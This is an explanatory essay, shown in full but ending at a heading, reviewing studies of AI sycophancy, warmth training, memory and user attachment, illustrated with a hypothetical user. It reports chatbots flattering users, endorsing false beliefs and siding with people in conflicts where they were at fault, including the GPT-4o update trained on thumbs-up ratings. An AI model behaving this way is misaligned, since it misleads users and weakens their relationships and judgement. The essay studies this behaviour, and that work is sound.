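*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study by the American mental health company Spring Health, examined which experiences go with a strong alliance between user and chatbot. The researchers paid 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression to use the company's prototype for about an hour a week over two weeks. After one week, the average alliance rating was just above the middle of the scale.

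The researchers then estimated how strongly each experience predicted alliance, holding the others constant. Feeling heard and validated had the largest coefficient (0.64), followed by feeling emotionally safe (0.46), feeling that the chatbot understood the user's needs (0.38) and finding its replies personalised (0.26). The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

This fits the idea that validation produces a bond, but people rated the experiences and the alliance in the same week. Someone who liked the chatbot might have rated it highly on everything. The data show some sign of this. Alliance scores correlated at 0.81 with ratings of how acceptable people found the chatbot, and the researchers had to drop their question about trust because it overlapped too much with the other ratings.

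"Heard and validated" is also ambiguous. The company had designed the chatbot to reflect people's feelings and avoid prescriptive advice, so users may have felt validated without the chatbot telling them they were right about anything. If so, acknowledging feelings may be enough to build a bond, and a developer could design a chatbot to do that without endorsing users' beliefs or actions.

The qualities that made people feel close to the chatbot were not clearly the ones that helped them. Users improved somewhat more than others if their first impression was that the chatbot understood their needs, was professional and gave personalised replies (correlations of 0.22 to 0.29). First impressions of feeling validated or emotionally safe had no significant link to improvement. The finding is tentative because the study had 125 people and no comparison group, but it is a reason not to treat a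 warm first impression as evidence of benefit.

Some people also notice when an AI validates too much. *A bridge, not a destination* (Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga, 2026) analysed 7,949 YouTube comments on videos about AI and mental health. One of its five themes was that AI is comforting but overly validating, and it describes users who ask the AI to be more critical or deliberately test its answers. Such users may enjoy an AI's support without taking its agreement as evidence that they are right.

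### Adjusting how much an AI seeks a relationship

Experimenters can't make people feel affection for an AI, but they can randomly assign them an AI designed to encourage it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

They controlled the AI with a *steering vector*. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues took about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other kept its distance. They used these pairs to find a list of numbers, v, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it to the activations and the second kind more likely when they subtracted it. During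 the trials, they changed the activations h at one of the model's middle layers to:

h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength. At 0, the model (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) behaves as usual. At +1, it jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and shows personal interest in the user. At −1, it is cold and formal. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and its replies stayed coherent.

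The researchers could have given the models the same instructions in writing, but users can override written instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of style, such as talking like close friends, strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions shifted by about four points.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials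 are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

People who got one of the two warm settings became more attached to the AI than those who got one of the two cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, they scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood, 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended, and 2 to 3 points higher on relying on the AI and confiding in it. They also rated it about 14 points closer to the "friend" end of a scale from tool to friend, though most people still saw it as more of a tool.

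Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because an AI that displays too much emotion or claims a life of its own puts people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the neutral setting.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he hardly enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the AI after each conversation. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt that the conversations had finished.

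In the first session, people found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm AI and came to enjoy the cold one more. They never found the warm AI significantly more helpful. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster at the warmer ones. People given a warm AI also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single session had no such effect a month later.

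These changes are modest. Ratings of how engaging the warm AI was fell by about 3 points over the month. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and the larger rise at warmer settings was barely statistically significant. Feeling a little sad at the end of a daily routine is also much milder than the grief some users report when a companion app changes.

The researchers also measured behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and letting them either leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left (66 points versus 36), which suggests that the weekly question measured something real. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest AI, so the warm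 and cold settings did not differ significantly on average.

The researchers also estimated whether liking and wanting had gone up or down for each participant. Both rose in 45% of people, but in 23% liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. This pattern was more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm AI than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, by about one extra case for every 11 people. A small drop in liking and a small rise in wanting were enough to put someone in this group, so being in it is far from a diagnosis. Still, Ruth could enjoy her evening chats less than she did in the spring and find it harder to skip one.

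The growing attachment may be cause for concern because it didn't appear to make people happier or less lonely. The warm and cold groups ended the month with about the same emotional health, and the confidence interval excluded differences larger than 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health didn't differ significantly. A warm AI improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 points more than a cold one, but this benefit faded over the month.

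#### Warmth or agreement?

The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, so the differences between participants' versions were probably smaller, but those with warmer versions probably still received more agreement. Kirk and colleagues therefore show that relationship-seeking behaviour causes attachment, but not how much of the effect comes from agreement.

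Sycophancy kept rising up to a setting of 1, while attachment peaked at 0.5. This suggests that either more agreement doesn't always increase attachment or something else also affected it. For example, agreement may still have increased attachment at 1 while the AI's displays of emotion reduced it. A steering vector for agreement alone would separate these effects.

Sadness at parting also grew in the cold settings, even though the AI avoided a relationship and was probably less sycophantic. This suggests people can come to miss an AI simply because they talk to it every day.

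### Five days of relationship advice

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar effect of repeated contact in a study of personalisation, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that had no information about them, one given summaries of earlier conversations, or one given a profile based on a long survey. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one attention check.

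Each day, participants chose from seven pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. It rose at about the same rate in all three groups, and the group averages ranged only from 4.16 to 4.22, even though participants rated the personalised chatbots as much more tailored to them. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had little effect on attachment, although people clearly noticed it.

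Repeated use therefore mattered more than personalisation, but its effect could have several causes. Every participant received relationship advice, and every group's chatbot may have validated them. The researchers didn't vary sycophancy, and they name its interaction with personalisation as a question for future work. The topics may also have made the conversations more personal over time. The first on the list was what people value in a relationship, and later ones included a time someone had hurt them and a difficult conversation they needed to have. If people took the topics in that order, the topics could explain some of the growing closeness.

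The rise in closeness also seems to conflict with the four-week trial, in which people felt less understood as the weeks went by, but both results could hold if a bond grows quickly in the first week and feeling understood fades after that. The DeepMind trial ended after five conversations, and Kirk and colleagues first asked about attachment at that same point, on the first Friday. People's view of the AI as a friend or a tool fits this account, since it did not change significantly after the first weekly survey.

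#### Taking the chatbot's advice

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would act on the chatbot's advice from that day. Their willingness rose by 0.08 points per session as they grew closer to the chatbot. Closeness may have caused this rise, but participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, which is a good reason to follow its advice.

Personalisation at first made people less willing to act on advice, by 0.34 points with the memory chatbot and 0.39 with the survey-based one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. That can't easily explain the memory chatbot's result, because it had no memories yet on the first day. The researchers note that its instructions already differed from the unpersonalised chatbot's, which may have affected its advice. The survey group's willingness then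 rose faster, closing about half the gap by the fifth day.

A separate task tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. The researchers offered 10 cents for each physically possible use and another $2 if every use was possible. Participants could open a box of AI suggestions, some of which were impossible. People with personalised chatbots accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the others did. The memory group accepted on average about half a plausible suggestion more than the group without personalisation, but this result was exploratory and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran.

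This is reassuring about personalisation, but it doesn't show whether closeness makes people over-rely on an AI. Everyone did the task after five days of conversation, so there was no comparison group that hadn't talked with the AI first. A task about paperclips also leaves little room for flattery. Ruth might reject an absurd use for a paperclip, which she can check by imagining it, and still believe that her brother never cared about their mother, because she wants that to be true.

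### Why attached users would also be the most validated

Validation probably helps create the bond. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic AI more after a single exchange, and in a three-week trial of sycophantic AI, people felt increasingly understood. But people also grew closer to chatbots through repeated contact, even when the AI was cold. The two trials described above can't show whether validation or repeated contact has the larger influence, because neither varied agreement separately from everything else.

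Both influences would produce a correlation between attachment and validation, but repeated contact alone could produce one too. If an assistant takes the user's side in one conversation out of three, whoever the user is, someone who talks to it every evening for six months would hear about 60 times that they were right. Someone who talks to it once a week would hear it about nine times in the same period. If closeness grows with each conversation, the first person would also be more attached, even if agreement had no effect on attachment and attachment had no effect on the AI.

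The influences may also reinforce each other. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder at parting from the AI were more likely to want AI companionship in future. If they act on that wish, they will have more conversations and hear more agreement, which may make them even more attached. A one-time survey couldn't show where this cycle began.

Researchers could adjust for how much people use the AI. This would help show whether attached users give the same words more weight than other users do, but it could hide part of attachment's effect. If a user comes back every evening because she is attached to the AI, the extra agreement she hears is also a result of that attachment.

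## Whether a bond makes the AI validate more

Ruth hears a lot of agreement simply because she talks to her assistant every evening. She would hear even more if it agreed with her more readily than with other people. Experiments suggest that three things can make a model less accurate or more agreeable: training it to sound warm, a user who sounds sad and, in some models, a stored history of the user. There is little evidence that a user's affection has either effect.

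### How approval becomes agreement

Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals track whether a response is correct or safe, and others track whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

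Suppose a model writes two replies to Ruth's question about her brother. The frank one scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, and the agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. The agreeable reply scores higher once approval makes up more than about 29%, and at 40% it leads by 0.72 to 0.64. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could make a model sycophantic without intending to.

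OpenAI changed its rewards in this direction in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

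Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group who tried it early seemed to like it, and the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how much more sycophantic the model became, or how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal.

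Rewarding a model for users' approval tends to make it more agreeable to everyone. To agree more with attached users, it would have to respond to something in what they write. Training can teach it to do this, because training changes how likely a reply is *given a particular message*. If sad users reward comfort and punish correction more than cheerful users do, the model can learn to agree mainly when a message sounds sad. It could learn to agree with affectionate users in the same way. It might also pick up either habit from human writing, since people often soften the truth for a friend who is struggling.

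Companion apps may have a further incentive to validate users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists optimising for engagement as one possible cause of harmful behaviour, and notes that the developers of the companion chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimised for it. The paper presents the link to harm as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Training five models to be warmer

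The most direct evidence on warmth comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping each reply's meaning and accuracy. They then trained 2024 versions of five models on the warmer replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

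The researchers gave the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points.

In further tests, the researchers added a sentence or two to each question that stated a false belief, expressed a feeling, or described how the user saw the model. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them gently, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they're right.

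| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, compared with the originals |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Closeness to the model | No significant difference from adding nothing |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 points |

The result for false beliefs is the closest to harmful validation, because the model endorses a view the user has stated. When users expressed an emotion as well as a false belief, the gap between warm and original models was 12.1 points. The test questions all had known answers, though, unlike Ruth's question about her brother. The researchers report only early evidence that the warm models also approved of users' behaviour more often when giving personal advice.

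#### What the cold models rule out

Any further training can damage a model, so warmth might not have caused the extra errors. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This cold training changed error rates by anywhere from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

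This makes it unlikely that the choice of conversations or the training process caused the problem. Two other checks suggest that warmth was the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

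The researchers' definition of warmth included empathy, informal language, words like "we" and validating language, so the comparison with cold models can't show which of these caused the harm. A model trained on thousands of validating replies may go on to validate people's mistakes, even if a kind tone alone would have done no harm. Dialectical behaviour therapists are trained to be kind and still press for change, and the researchers suggest that examples of skilled therapists disagreeing warmly might teach a model to do the same.

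Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar on four models, but they were studying how warmth training makes it easier for people to trick a model into producing harmful material. Training on examples that paired disagreeable users with an assistant that stayed warm and calmed things down reduced this problem. So at least some of the harm seems to come from the examples developers choose, and warmth itself may be safer than the first study suggests. This result doesn't show whether the same examples would make a warm model better at contradicting false beliefs.

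Sycophancy also rose with warmth when Kirk and colleagues steered Llama-70b without retraining it. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three models to be warm, accuracy often fell too, though by less and not as consistently. Three methods therefore gave results in the same direction, but mostly in models from 2024. Developers of current systems may use more sophisticated training that avoids the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Developers of small companion apps are more likely to use the simple training that the study tested.

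### Sadness and affection

If Ruth comes home from the hospital and tells a warm model she is miserable while asking it a question, the model is more likely to answer wrongly than if she hadn't mentioned her mood. Someone with no attachment to the model would presumably get the same treatment if they wrote the same words, so Ruth's attachment would matter only if it led her to turn to the model when she was sad. Lonely or distressed users of a warm model could therefore be both more attached and worse informed than other users, even if neither they nor the model responded to the attachment itself.

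The result for closeness is weak evidence against the suggestion by Du and colleagues that systems become more sycophantic when the user frames the AI as a companion. One added sentence is a poor substitute for six months of confiding. The experiment also tested whether closeness made the damage from warmth training worse, so an ordinary model might still change its answers for an affectionate user, as long as a warm model changed its answers by a similar amount.

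When users expressed admiration or deference, the warm model's extra errors fell from 7.4 to 5.2 points. This is perhaps surprising, since an attached user might well look up to the AI, and one might expect a warm model to agree more with such a user. One possible reason for the drop is that people who defer to an expert seem ready to hear that they are wrong, so correcting them is less likely to offend. The study did not test that explanation.

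### What a long history adds

People who bond with an AI have usually talked with it a lot, and many assistants now keep some record of past conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether such a record makes models more agreeable. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects including coursework, cooking and stress.

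The researchers then put ten personal conflicts to five models. The conflicts came from the same kind of Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The researchers gave the model either the conflict alone or the conflict with a student's full chat history or a *memory profile*, a summary of the user drawn from that history. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

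| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The largest effects came from the memory profiles, even though a profile contains less about the user than the full history does. Each profile came with an instruction to personalise answers, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Consistent with this, when students rated how well two of the models could describe their personality, those models were not significantly more agreeable toward the students who rated them higher. An assistant that can describe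 Ruth well may therefore be no more agreeable than one that has a few facts about her and an instruction to personalise its answers.

Some of the effect came from giving the model any long text. The researchers also filled the history with conversations about facts and writing tasks that contained nothing about the student. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout's figures are less reliable because long histories often made it produce nonsense, and the researchers excluded those cases.

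A model can also take a user's side without saying that she is right. The researchers asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having a history made no difference on average, but when it let the model infer a student's politics accurately, the match rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Ruth has told her assistant her version of the family quarrel many times. The assistant could adopt her wording and say "setting a boundary" instead of "not answering his calls", without ever stating that her brother was at fault.

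None of these histories amounted to a bond. The students had used a new chatbot for everyday tasks for two weeks, and nobody compared students who had grown fond of it with those who hadn't. The researchers expect models to mirror users more over longer periods. The results also differed a lot between the five models, and the newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant increase. OpenAI concluded that memory had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

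Giving the AI memory did little to increase users' attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If memory still makes an AI more agreeable, two equally attached users could get very different amounts of agreement depending on whether they have memory turned on.

Ruth could also try asking about her brother in a new chat with memory turned off. In the experiment, removing the memory profile would have cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophantic replies from about 75% to 30%, but GPT 4.1 Mini's only from about 89% to 73%. Jain and colleagues suggest that developers could have the system also draft an answer without the history and, if the two answers differed, show the user another point of view.

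### Personal subjects and pushback

People who grow close to an AI may also start to bring it different questions. Ruth began with recipes and taxes, where there isn't much to flatter. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined how sycophancy varied by subject in real use. From a sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic used automated tools to pick out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader then checked whether Claude, the company's AI model, was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion.

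Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One common failure was agreeing that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, as Ruth's assistant did. These rates aren't comparable with the 30% to 73% in the Reddit tests, because the user in those tests was always in the wrong by the forum's standard, while many people who ask Claude for advice may deserve agreement.

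Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of conversations compared with 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic thinks this happens because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and because Claude gets only one side of the story.

Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in other areas (15% on average), but this can't explain much of the difference in sycophancy rates. If pushback added 9 points to the rate whatever the subject, then pushback in an extra 6% of conversations would add only about half a point. Pushback may raise the sycophancy rate more in relationship conversations than elsewhere, or the AI may agree with one-sided stories before the user argues at all.

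The study didn't measure how attached people were, so it can't show whether Claude gave in more often to users who were fond of it. It does suggest that a bond could increase validation by changing what people ask about. If Ruth's fondness leads her to ask about her brother instead of her taxes, she moves to a subject on which the AI is more sycophantic with everyone.

To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios that reproduced the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first answer or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new models had to continue these conversations as though they had written the earlier replies,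 which is hard because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two models. The difficulty of the test is also relevant to long bonds, because if Ruth's assistant has been agreeing with her about her brother since March and can still see those replies, they may make it harder for the assistant to change its position.

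### What developers test

In 2025, OpenAI began to test separately for *emotional reliance*, checking whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. It introduced the test in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on an update to ChatGPT's default model. The update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI made the emotional reliance test part of its standard checks before release.

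By September 2026, OpenAI's rules for users of all ages barred its models from encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI built that test from unusually difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

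Low estimates of harm in ordinary use may leave out some harmful validation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break the company's mental health rules, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI based this on having the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. Telling Ruth that she was right to cut off her brother would probably not break those rules, which helps explain why this rate is so far below the 25% that Anthropic found for sycophancy about relationships.

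Newer models don't always do better than earlier ones, either. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.8 on a group of safety tests that included user wellbeing. It described the later Claude Mythos 5.1's results on a similar group of tests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

A model could pass tests of emotional reliance and sycophancy and still agree more with people who are attached to it. The first kind of test can catch a model that tells a user it is the only one who understands her, and the second can catch one that agrees with users too much on average. To find out whether affection itself makes a model agree more, a developer could give it the same family quarrel after three different histories: one where the user is affectionate, one of equal length where she is friendly but businesslike, and one where she is as affectionate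 as in the first but also sad. If the model sided with her more often after the first history than after the second, her affection would have changed its answer.

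## What experiments show about who is swayed by validation

Ruth's attachment to her assistant could lead her to give its agreement more weight, even if it agrees with her no more often than with anyone else. That agreement deserves less weight the more often the assistant would also have agreed if she had been wrong.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right to cut off her brother. She believes her assistant would agree with her 80% of the time if she was right and 20% of the time if she was wrong. By Bayes' rule, its yes should raise her confidence to 80%:

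(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Now suppose it really agrees with people 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Then its yes is almost worthless:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The error grows if Ruth keeps asking. If she treats each yes as fresh evidence, she would be 99.9% sure after five. At the true rates, five independent yeses would justify only 64% confidence, and hers aren't independent, because the assistant has heard only her side of the story each time.

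Attachment could affect this calculation by making Ruth overestimate the assistant's honesty, and it could also lead her to hear fewer other opinions. If her aunt thinks she was wrong, and is as reliable as Ruth believes the assistant to be, hearing from both would bring Ruth back to 50%. But if Ruth spends her evenings with the assistant and never rings her aunt, she stays at 80%, even though she trusts the assistant no more than before.

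If attachment inflates trust in the AI, an experiment that gives each participant one reply and then asks how sure they are could detect this as moderation, meaning that the reply sways more attached participants more. The experiment would miss the effect of losing a second opinion, such as an aunt's, because no participant hears one.

### Perfect reasoners can be misled

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of updating over a long time. They use *delusional spiralling* to mean that long conversations with a chatbot leave someone very confident of an outlandish belief. They wanted to know whether this could happen even to a user who makes no reasoning errors.

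Their simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
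3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it chooses, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she just gave. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random, so each report raises or lowers her odds on the falsehood by a factor of 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of it once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds.

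An impartial chatbot (π = 0) almost never misled the user. Users were misled significantly more often at π = 0.1, and in half of the conversations at π = 1. The chatbot has no aim of its own in this model. If the user drifts toward the false belief, she voices it more often, gets more support for it, and drifts further. A chatbot that invented claims at random also misled users, but significantly less often, because its errors didn't follow their opinions.

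Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the user states the false belief, a chatbot choosing between two true facts can find one that supports the belief 64% of the time, whereas a fact picked at random would support it 40% of the time.

Warning the user also helped. An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as she goes along. She spiralled much less often, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range she spiralled less, because the chatbot agreed so constantly that she could tell it was sycophantic. An informed user was worse off with a sycophant that told only the truth than with one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

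This model doesn't include affection, so people could spiral without any. But attachment might change two of the model's features. Naive users assume the chatbot chooses its evidence fairly, and neither naive nor informed users hear from anyone else. If attachment made informed users behave like naive ones, it could do a lot of damage. The simulation can't show whether attachment has this effect, and since the researchers chose its settings somewhat arbitrarily, its rates don't predict how many real users will spiral.

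Real people also gain confidence from uninformative agreement, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) found in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, an AI showed participants more sequences, and they gave their best guess and how sure they were of it. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a confirming AI might show them 8-10-12, which fits both their guess and the real rule, so they couldn't use it to work out which was correct.

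When the AI showed sequences chosen without regard to participants' guesses, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the AI was instructed to confirm their guesses and 5.9% with an ordinary GPT-5.1. The ordinary model also inflated people's confidence about as much as the confirming one. The comparisons of confidence are a little less reliable because more people in the group with unrelated sequences left before giving a final rating. The typical participant finished in under six minutes, which is hardly enough time to form an attachment to a chatbot.

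### Being told you were right

The version of Cheng and colleagues' study published in *Science* in March 2026 comes much closer to Ruth's family quarrel than number sequences do. Besides the Reddit conflicts, they gave the 11 models thousands of ordinary requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On the harmful acts, the models sided with the user in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

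The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit conflict and read one reply, which either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, the live-chat experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns. Afterwards, they rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic reply on seven-point scales.

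| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's supposed source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read non-sycophantic replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. An exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

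The effects were smaller when the conflict was real. This may be because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about ones they have just read, or because eight turns of chat work differently from a single written verdict. The participants had no history with the AI, but one conversation still made them surer of themselves and less inclined to make peace, so an AI's validation can sway people who have no attachment to it.

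It is less clear how much of the effect came from validation. The alternative was an AI that disapproved of what the participant had done, so the difference combines the effect of approval with the effect of disapproval. In Ruth's invented calculation, a yes from a source she trusts takes her from 50% to 80%, and a no takes her down to 20%. An experimenter who compared only those two outcomes would find a gap of 60 points, twice the 30-point effect of the yes. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read it as mild approval.

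### Validation compared with something milder

Experiments on political opinions offer a cleaner test. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate them, another with one instructed to question their beliefs, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

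Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable one made them less so. Because these effects went in opposite directions, sycophancy must have done more than spare people a challenge. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. They thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to the sycophantic one.

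The third experiment, with 1,183 people, is the most useful for thinking about attachment. Rathje and colleagues separated two things that sycophantic chatbots usually do together. Some versions of the chatbot gave facts supporting the person's side, and others only validated the person. People's attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came mainly from the validation.

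So the part of a sycophantic reply that makes people like a chatbot may not be the part that changes their minds. If that holds for personal matters too, Ruth could grow fond of her assistant because it always takes her side, but be misled because it lists her brother's failings and leaves out his reasons. Her attachment would then not have caused her mistake. Personal quarrels may be different, though. An AI has few public facts about Ruth's brother to select from, so a bare "you were right" might be more persuasive there than in a debate about gun control.

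#### A sycophantic AI that moderated people's choices

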